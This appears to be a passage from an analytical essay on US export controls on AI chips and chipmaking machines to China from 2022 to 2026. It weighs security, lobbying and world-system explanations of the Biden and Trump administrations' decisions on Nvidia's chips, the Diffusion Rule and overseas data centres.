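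US officials first planned controls on chipmaking machines, then extended the plan to AI chips. Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, and while China still found it hard to make advanced chips itself. In August, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official said the controls were not a response to the episode, but that it made the need for speed clearer. The NZ Herald reported in October that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made an attack on Taiwan seem more real to American officials.

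This history supports the state-centric account better than the lobbying account. Officials went ahead knowing they might hurt Nvidia's sales. The rule surprised the company, and worried company leaders contacted the White House only after the announcement. The cloud companies were represented on the commission, but The Wire China does not describe any of them lobbying for a chip ban.

Medeiros and Trebat would look for commercial influence further back, in the funding of think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by a co-founder of Facebook, funded the centre where several of the controls' designers had worked. But Facebook had nothing obvious to gain from a ban on chip sales to China.

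The Cairo Review gives a more critical account, in which a worry about anyone misusing advanced AI became a worry about China in particular. According to Transformer, people in Washington also came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas became popular after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so they explain the later tightening of the controls better than they explain the original rule.

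### Tighter rules in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia responded to the first rule by designing two chips for the Chinese market that the rule did not cover, the A800 and the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned those too. It dropped the condition on data transfer, so a company could no longer avoid the rule by slowing a chip's connections. It also extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

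Before the revision, officials had argued for months about how powerful a chip Nvidia should be allowed to sell. The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed allowing one roughly equal to the A800. The White House and the three other agencies involved refused, according to a single anonymous source in The Wire China. The source could be wrong, but the outcome fits this account, and if it is right, Commerce lost the argument despite being the agency most sympathetic to Nvidia's sales.

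Nvidia still had a weaker chip, the H20, that it could sell in China without a licence. Biden's former officials insist that they would have banned it eventually. The delay is some evidence against the view that they cared only about security, though they may simply have been slow.

Lobbying seems to have affected how strict the controls on chipmaking machines were, and the toolmakers did better at it than Nvidia. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the rules stifled their ability to compete with foreign companies. They hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent letters to Congress and federal agencies. One person familiar with the discussions said that the toolmakers had persuaded many officials to rely on narrowly targeted rules, which let the companies keep a great deal of business in China. A former Commerce official recalled that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn",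 and might have done better by arguing about where to draw it.

The United States also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers. This stopped China from buying elsewhere, but it also restrained the American companies' competitors, so it fits either a security or a commercial motive. The timing is more informative, because officials who mainly wanted to help American toolmakers would have waited for the allies. The United States acted alone in October 2022, got its allies' agreement only in January 2023, and kept stricter rules than theirs afterwards.

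Congress pushed for tighter controls. In 2023 a Republican-led House committee accused the Bureau of Industry and Security of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies before national security. In October 2024 news broke that TSMC might have inadvertently made chips for Huawei. That December, the bureau restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory. South Korean companies hold most of the memory market, so Washington could make it harder for China to produce AI chips with relatively little loss to American sellers. The bureau also claimed jurisdiction over more chipmaking machines made abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

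In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra recommends further limits on the components of chipmaking machines and says these would also help the toolmakers defend their advantages. At least one designer of the controls therefore saw security as compatible with an American industry's long-term position.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls on AI chips to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

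- The United States and eighteen close allies and partners could buy as many chips as they liked.
- About 120 countries faced caps on how many they could import. Large cloud firms from the top tier could get general permission to build data centres there if they kept most of their compute in top-tier countries.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo remained almost entirely cut off.

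The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware.

Officials feared that China was getting chips through other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that China's best chips were about five years behind, which gave its companies a strong reason to look for American ones abroad. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, described a trade-off in which having more American chips around the world makes it more likely that some will reach China, while tighter restrictions leave more room for Chinese suppliers.

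Concern about smuggling does not fully explain the tiers. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group even though they belong to NATO. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* quotes the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, who thought the ban on exports to China made sense but limits on 120 other countries looked more like protectionism. *America's plan to control global AI*, in Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, interprets the rule as a way to shape what other countries do with AI by giving chips to those Washington favours and denying them to others. GZERO Media's *Biden has one week left* describes it as a way to maintain American dominance and keep China from catching up commercially or militarily.

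The Diffusion Rule is the best evidence for the world-system account in this period. Its top tier consisted mostly of rich countries that Wallerstein would have placed in the core, and the rule would have kept most of the computing power there. A state concerned about its safety had less reason to limit chip sales to friendly countries. But the rule was also expensive for American companies that wanted to sell there. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass", and the Trump administration repealed it in May 2025.

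### What the controls cost American companies

China accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13 per cent in 2024. Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled because demand for AI chips grew fast, but its total sales grew nearly fivefold. If China's share had stayed at 21 per cent and sales elsewhere had been the same, Nvidia's revenue in 2024 would have been about a tenth higher. The real loss may have been smaller, since Nvidia might not have been able to make that many more chips.

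Like the chip industry's trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council has opposed stricter controls, according to Transformer. The council represents companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied a wider group of companies. It matched Chinese additions to the Entity List and two similar government lists with data on who supplies whom, and found 156 American suppliers with share price data whose customers the government had listed between 2010 and 2022.

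The study compared each supplier's share price after a listing with the price predicted from its usual relationship to the market. Over the next 20 days the shares did 2.5 per cent worse than predicted, an average loss of $857 million in market value. Multiplying that loss by 156 suppliers gives the estimate of about $130 billion.

Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. The affected suppliers lost 8.6 per cent of their revenue and 6.6 per cent of their jobs relative to the others, but their investment did not fall significantly. They failed to replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass the goods on.

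The study is limited as evidence about the chip ban because it measures the effect of listing particular customers, whereas the 2022 rule covered every buyer in China. Its revenue and employment data also end in 2022, so almost all of them predate the rule. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may overreact. In a later paper, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that mutual funds holding the affected shares earned lower returns, so the losses spread beyond the suppliers.

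These losses count against the view that companies dictate export policy, but they don't refute the world-system account. Crosignani and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Liu and co-authors in which comprehensive chip restrictions could leave the United States better off overall. Their own findings about China suggest otherwise. The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and foreign companies that already sold to them earned more. If that pattern continues, the controls will help create the competitors that a country defending a monopoly would want to prevent.

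The companies also received little that looks like compensation for lost sales. The CHIPS and Science Act passed two months before the first rule, and the toolmakers could hope to sell equipment to the factories it subsidised. Nvidia, which outsources its manufacturing, could expect much less from it. Sullivan presented the subsidies and the export controls as parts of one technology strategy, but did not describe the subsidies as compensation. The evidence therefore supports the alliance account only weakly.

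### Whether a broad ban fits a military purpose

A ban on sales to every company in China looks too broad if officials wanted only to keep AI chips from the Chinese army. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) says Washington should stop sales to the military, but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". An Nvidia spokesperson compared commercial chips to jetliners and pickup trucks, which American companies can sell freely.

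Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the stated military purpose of the controls "a nice lie". He thinks that China's army will use AI whether or not Washington restricts a particular chip, and that the controls are really aimed at ordinary business and consumer uses. Ball did not design the Biden administration's rules, so his opinion is weak evidence of what its officials believed, but his argument is still worth addressing.

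The Bureau of Industry and Security gave part of a security explanation for its chip export controls in 2022. The Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, under a policy called military-civil fusion. An American exporter therefore can't easily tell where a chip will end up, and a ban on sales to known military buyers would be easy to evade.

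This is a reasonable argument for suspecting civilian buyers, but it leaves out how many chips a buyer needs. An army that needs a few hundred chips to analyse satellite pictures can probably smuggle them in or make do with older ones, which would be much harder for a company that needs 25,000 chips to train one model. The ban was therefore better suited to slowing China's frontier developers than to keeping AI out of its army. The original condition on data transfer suggests the same purpose, because fast connections matter most when thousands of chips work on one model.

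Sullivan later defended the controls in similar terms, telling The Wire China that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender. If officials believed this in 2022, a broad ban was a sensible security policy, for much the same reasons that Hendrycks and colleagues give for fearing a rival's superintelligence project. If they instead expected AI mainly to make Chinese companies more productive, the ban was a way to hold back China's economy. A realist could still defend the ban, since a richer China can afford a stronger army, but this argument makes the statecentric account hard to distinguish from the world-system account.

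### How well the predictions held

A ban on selling an input usually protects companies that compete with the buyers and hurts the companies that sell it. The ban on selling advanced chipmaking machines to China protected American chip designers from Chinese competition but hurt the toolmakers. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips there left Chinese customers with no better supplier than Huawei, which makes it hard to explain as a defense of an American monopoly in chips. The world-system account explains the controls on machines quite well, but it explains the ban on chips only if officials wanted to protect American model developers.

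This is unlikely to have been their main motive in October 2022, because the developers had little revenue to protect and the known designers of the controls came from security research. A supporter of the world-system account could reply that officials were anticipating a new industry, and Sullivan did speak in September of new industries that would drive American prosperity. But the military and strategic explanation of the original chip ban requires fewer assumptions.

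Stronger evidence would come from officials who expected the ban to make American companies lose their lead and imposed it anyway. Chhabra's later comments suggest that he did not see the choice this way. He thought it had been unwise for China to depend on American technology ever since Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei under Trump. If China was going to build its own chip industry anyway, refusing to sell it chips would cost American companies less in the long run, which made it easier to choose refusal over keeping China dependent on American chips.

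The state-centric account also fits the events of 2023 well, when officials closed the gap Nvidia had found in the export controls and overruled the Commerce Department's softer proposal. It fits the H20 and the 2025 caps on chip exports to friendly countries less well.

Companies' access to officials explains some details of the controls, such as the toolmakers' continued sales in China, but it did not stop the government from restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips there. Transformer writes that the Biden administration's approach reflected the worldview of companies like Anthropic, which favours tight controls. A supporter of the lobbying account might therefore answer that Anthropic's lobbying succeeded where Nvidia's failed. But Anthropic was about a year old when Biden approved the first controls, and its agreement with the government does not show which of them persuaded the other.

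## Chip export controls in 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026 the Trump administration stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, dropped the Diffusion Rule, allowed the blocked chip again, approved a much better one, and then restricted the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. China was the main rival and Nvidia the leading chip seller throughout, so explaining the reversals also requires something that changed, such as officials' estimates of Chinese chips, the state of trade talks with Beijing, or who had influence over the president.

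### The end of the Diffusion Rule

In May 2025, days before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The decision benefited Nvidia and buyers in the countries that would have faced caps. The large American cloud firms had mixed interests, because the rule would have limited how much they could build in those countries but given them easier access to chips there than local competitors had.

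The repeal fits several motives. More sales to Poland or Brazil meant more revenue for American companies, and an official who worried mainly about China could also favour those sales because they kept Huawei out of those markets.

The department put nothing in the rule's place, which is more revealing. A Chinese company could not legally buy the most advanced chips, but it seemed free to rent time on them in another country. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. No new rule addressed the practice for eighteen months. An administration concerned above all with China's access to compute could have lifted the caps on friendly countries and still limited what anyone rented to Chinese developers.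 The administration adopted roughly that policy in November 2026.

Officials may have delayed restricting remote access to advanced AI chips partly because they doubted that they had the power to do so. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security had once advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and that it had backed a bill in Congress on remote access. But the bureau eventually acted without the bill, and even took the position that renting such chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023.

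### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to China, which stopped those sales. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments. In return, Nvidia agreed to give the government a share of the revenue, which news outlets put at 15 per cent.

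Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who repeated his argument for keeping China dependent on American chips. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led those in the administration who agreed. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep".

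Lutnick said on television that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". A security-minded official could sincerely believe in this dependence strategy, but a government pursuing it had good reason not to announce it. The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers to avoid the H20.

Nvidia's payment of 15 per cent of the price is harder to explain by security. It does not make an H20 any less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chip is harmless, there was no security reason to block it. Officials may have thought the risk small and wanted something for accepting it, but then they were treating a security control as something they could sell.

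Beijing's leverage may also explain the H20 decision. China had limited exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers needed, and the administration was trying to reach a trade deal. Some China hawks assumed that the decision was meant to win concessions in the talks. If they were right, Washington yielded to pressure from another state and allowed Nvidia's sales as part of a wider bargain. Huang was lobbying during the same months as the trade talks, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

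### The approval of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 and can train modern frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The US government takes a 25 per cent cut. TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia has to send them to the United States for inspection before they go on to China. This route also lets the government collect its cut as an import duty, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

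Tom's Hardware reports that the decision to allow H200 sales to China followed months of debate, in which officials came to think the bans were speeding up the growth of China's chip industry. Huawei's chips were still worse than Nvidia's, but buyers increasingly found them good enough. Officials hoped the sales would slow Huawei down while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed out of China's reach.

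The state-centric account can explain that reasoning well. Officials saw that China's chips had improved, which weakened the case for denying it chips. But the reported reasoning became public along with the decision it justified, and Chhabra, who helped design the Biden administration's controls, had drawn the opposite conclusion from China's efforts to build its own chips.

Under Grieco's formula for relative gains, the 25 per cent charge could make sense as a security measure if it raises the price that Chinese buyers pay. In the earlier invented example, the sale was worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China, and a government with a k of 3 valued it at −5. If Nvidia pays the charge out of its profits, money moves from an American company to the American government and the result stays the same. If Chinese buyers pay 2 more for their chips, the American gain rises to 12 and the Chinese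 gain falls to 13, so the sale is worth 12 − 3 × (13 − 12), or 9, and the government approves it. But this calculation assumes that money and military strength are interchangeable, and an official who feared a Chinese lead in AI weapons would feel little safer because Washington had received a quarter of the price.

The way officials handled the licences is better evidence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. In early 2026, according to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for the sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter explained their position on a call with US agencies. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes. The Information's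 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and an official who wanted China to become dependent needed terms that Chinese buyers would accept. Even so, the conditions were meant to restrain those buyers. American and Chinese companies worked together on their common interest, while security officials and politicians opposed them. The episode fits Emmanuel's view that the search for profit spreads technology while rivalry between states hinders its spread.

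The House Foreign Affairs Committee later revealed that the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them had been H200s, they would have supplied about half the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Thousands were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips could justify large sales to ordinary businesses, but approvals for companies that the Pentagon considered a military concern are harder to explain that way.

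Few H200 chips arrived in China at first, because Beijing was holding back large-scale imports. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The delay made the concession smaller, because the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump approved it and two generations behind by November.

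### The rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the US government restricted access to rented compute. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs permission. Those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get a licence.

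The bureau argued that Chinese developers could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons design, espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. It will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Chinese developers still lose the most. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia may lose their best customers, and Nvidia may sell fewer chips to those operators. Chinese chipmakers could gain if developers turn to them instead.

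One exception supports the security explanation. The new limit on renting does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online, because the bureau thinks they do not pose the same threat. These systems are central to the business of ByteDance, which competes with Meta and Google. A government that mainly wanted to hold back China's technology companies would have had little reason to exempt these systems. The threshold fits the stated purpose less well, because it is a small fraction of the computing power used to train GPT-4 and so also affects Chinese companies far from the frontier.

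Officials also had evidence that Chinese developers were getting around the existing controls. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. They do not show whether developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, but either would worry a security-minded official. But officials and journalists had made similar claims before, so this evidence does not explain why the government acted in November rather than earlier.

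### The exemption for American companies

The November rule requires licences for five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exemption for American companies requires monthly reporting.

Lane's idea of protection rent describes the exemption's value well. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian competitor each plan a data centre in Malaysia that would earn $10 million a month, and a licence takes four months. The wait costs the Malaysian company $40 million in earnings, a loss Microsoft avoids because its government exempts it from the licence requirement.

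There is a reasonable security case for the exemption. Washington can demand records and prosecute managers much more easily at an American company than at a Malaysian one. The exemption also waives only the licence requirement for the five countries, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent thousands of chips to Alibaba.

But nationality is a crude measure of risk. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a California server maker, with smuggling, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Officials could have exempted any operator that passed an inspection, whatever its nationality. They took a similar approach to the United Arab Emirates, where deals involving only preapproved entities need no licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

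The strongest sign of a commercial interest is that the new exemption covers only American firms, whereas the Diffusion Rule also favoured large cloud firms from close allies. A British or Japanese cloud firm therefore now needs a licence to bring advanced chips into Malaysia. The state-centric account predicts that Washington will trust its allies more than its rivals, but it does not explain why an ally's company should face more paperwork than an American one with the same customers. The world-system account does, since American companies already dominate the profitable business of owning data centres abroad. Benefiting from the exemption does not prove that those companies asked for it, and officials may have found American firms easier to supervise.

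### Treasury against Commerce

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement includes an unusual disclaimer that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, had written the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

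Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly said that Lutnick's department was holding up tighter controls that the Treasury and the State Department wanted, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Trump defended Lutnick, saying that he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

Treating the American state as a single actor overlooks this dispute. The Commerce Department had also reportedly argued for a softer limit in 2023, under a different president and secretary, so its sympathy for exporters seems lasting. This fits Krasner's account, which looked for the national interest mainly in the White House and the State Department. But Trump's defence of Lutnick suggests a motive other than Nvidia's revenue. If Lutnick was trying to protect the trade truce, he held back for fear of Chinese retaliation, which a realist would count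 as a reason of state.

Congress fit Krasner's work less well. In 2026 legislators from both parties wanted tighter controls than the administration did, and Republicans were among its sharpest critics. The Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee* reports that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify. Lawmakers also criticised the administration for refusing to put dozens of Chinese companies on the Entity List.

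The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry had already called it economic coercion, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The two leaders were friendly but left the chip dispute unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who advised Beijing not to reimpose its rare-earth controls, because that would destroy the truce.

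A government that put trade first would probably have waited until after the summit, unless it wanted to use the rule in bargaining. But the agencies that had pushed for the rule did not then ask for more restrictions. After returning from Asia, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were necessary (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

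Two days later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on the Entity List. US authorities had been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing cost it little. Chris McGuire, who worked on the Biden administration's controls, complained that the department had left out the designation that extends a listing to chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

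### Nvidia stops its licensed sales

On 17 November Nvidia told investors that in the previous quarter it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It said it was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

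The decision is puzzling because the November rule did not ban these sales. One possible reason is Beijing's resistance. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, so Nvidia may have had little reason to send more. Another possible reason is legal and political risk. Several congressional committees were investigating the company, and it announced a new board committee on national security and export controls on the same day. The chairman, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

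The sales had also become small by Nvidia's standards. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter without any licensed Hopper sales to China, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. The $2.4 billion is less than 2 per cent of that, far below China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. The government's 25 per cent would have been about $600 million for the quarter. These figures exclude chips that Nvidia sold to data centres outside China that have Chinese customers.

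If Nvidia withdrew because of the risk, the government got a result similar to a ban without imposing one. A list of regulations or a count of rejected licences would not include this use of state power. In that case, Nvidia might also return when the investigations end.

### What Nvidia and Anthropic stood to gain

Nvidia wanted to sell the H200 in China both for the immediate revenue and to keep developers there using CUDA, the software with which most AI developers program Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers who keep using CUDA will find it harder to move to Huawei later, so sales in China also defend Nvidia's position in the rest of the world. AMD was more cautious in public. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled" but also argued for spreading American technology as widely as possible.

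Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule and asked for a stricter version. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting the millions of chips it would need to match American developers.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree with him. Chinese developers offer cheap or free models that compete with its own, and having fewer chips would make those models harder to improve. Anthropic might also gain as a buyer of compute. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, Nvidia was already making fewer H200s to free capacity for newer chips that American cloud firms and others had ordered. Large Chinese orders for the H200 would have competed for that capacity.

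However, Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. This is some evidence that its leaders believe what they say about Chinese AI, but it does not show that they would have supported export controls that hurt Anthropic badly.

Srnicek's account of rival groups of companies would explain the changes in policy by which group had more influence. It works well for 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive could speak to the president directly, Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation, and policy moved in Nvidia's favour. It works less well for November 2026, when policy moved towards what Anthropic wanted. Although Nvidia had just lost its best advocate, there is little sign that Anthropic had gained one.

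The November rule also divided Nvidia and Amazon. Srnicek groups both as infrastructure sellers and expects them to want open markets, but the exemption favoured Amazon and not Nvidia.

Companies' demands also changed with what seemed politically possible. When the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World. By September, after the H20 reversal, executives were openly arguing for wider sales of American AI technology. The policy change, which lobbying may have helped bring about, also made it safer for companies to lobby.

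### Jensen Huang's access to the president

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that chip policy depended to some extent on the friendship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump, which none of the accounts predicts. Nvidia objected to the Biden administration's controls without success. It made similar arguments to the Trump administration, and Huang won permission to sell China the H20 and then the H200. But Trump never agreed to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, although the company had pushed for it.

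On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect the executive of spying for China and are investigating whether she helped smuggle chips. According to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*, Beijing denies having tried to spy on Huang, and he has told members of Congress that he does not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset or that he gave her confidential information.

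Nvidia's board rejected Huang's offer to return. Trump then called publicly for his reinstatement, and Vice President JD Vance made the case to board members, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The board voted unanimously to bring him back on 23 November. Trump said the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do". *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls.

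A supporter of the world-system account could reply that Huang had access because he ran Nvidia. The company's share price rose by 31 per cent on the day he returned, which helped to end a seven-day fall in the American stock market. Any president has reason to care who manages a company of that size. This explains why the head of Nvidia can get a meeting at the White House, but not why Biden's officials could refuse the company, whereas Trump agreed to much of what it asked. Nvidia's growth between the two presidencies may account for some of the difference, and the rest probably comes from how the two presidents made decisions. Krasner expected the White House to be well insulated from companies, but under Trump Nvidia had most success there and met resistance from the Treasury, the State Department and Congress.

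The scandal was an accident that no theory of world politics would predict. It may have hastened the release of the November rule, which came four days after Huang resigned, by drawing attention to Megaspeed and removing the rule's most influential opponent. But officials must have been preparing the rule for some time, since it runs to 132 pages and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls it "long-awaited". The Republican losses in the midterm elections could also have hastened its release, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions that observers expected intense scrutiny from Congress.

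The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed within hours of Huang's reinstatement, and the rule was still in force in early December, which suggests that his access was not the main influence on policy. But ten days is a short time, and officials may revise the rule after the deadline for companies' comments on 19 January 2027. Chance and personality probably mattered more to Nvidia's decision to stop its licensed sales than to the rule, since Nvidia announced that decision during the eleven days when Huang was not in charge.

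## Who pays for frontier AI in the United States and China, and who can overrule whom

Jensen Huang influenced American chip policy by talking to the president. Companies also have influence because they pay for AI, and a government would have to spend an enormous amount to get the technology without them. Companies pay for almost all of it in the United States, while governments pay for a larger share in China. But several clashes between governments and companies in their own countries show that whoever pays is not always in charge.

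### American companies and the Pentagon

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lasting assets. Their planned spending totalled more than $640 billion in January and about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI is the main reason for the increase.

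The spending now takes nearly all the cash these businesses bring in. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026 and earned $498 billion in cash from their operations. A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

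The Pentagon spends far less on AI, though its plans have grown quickly. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports that it requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems for the 2026 financial year, most of it for aerial drones. For 2027, it requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure alone and another $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, according to the Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Congress would have to provide the 2027 money separately from the annual spending bills.

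MeriTalk describes the $46 billion as part of a multi-year effort. Even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year, it would equal only about 6 per cent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The Pentagon's entire budget request for 2027, including soldiers' pay, ships and missiles, is $1.45 trillion, about twice the companies' planned spending.

The $46 billion would still make the Department of War less dependent on cloud firms. The department complains that it has bought clusters of AI chips piecemeal, and it wants the government to own much more of the computing power it uses. But it would still need a developer's models to run in its data centres.

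In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the $47 billion in yearly revenue that Timcke reports for the company in mid-2026. The Pentagon could not have expected to control such a company by threatening to stop buying from it.

Federal funding for AI research outside defence would not give Washington much control either. Segal puts it at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 financial year.

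### Public and private money in China

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and about $12 billion in China. This comparison exaggerates the gap in total spending because it leaves out much of what Chinese state funds and established companies spend. The American figure also overlaps with the capital spending above, since developers use investors' money to rent data centres from cloud firms.

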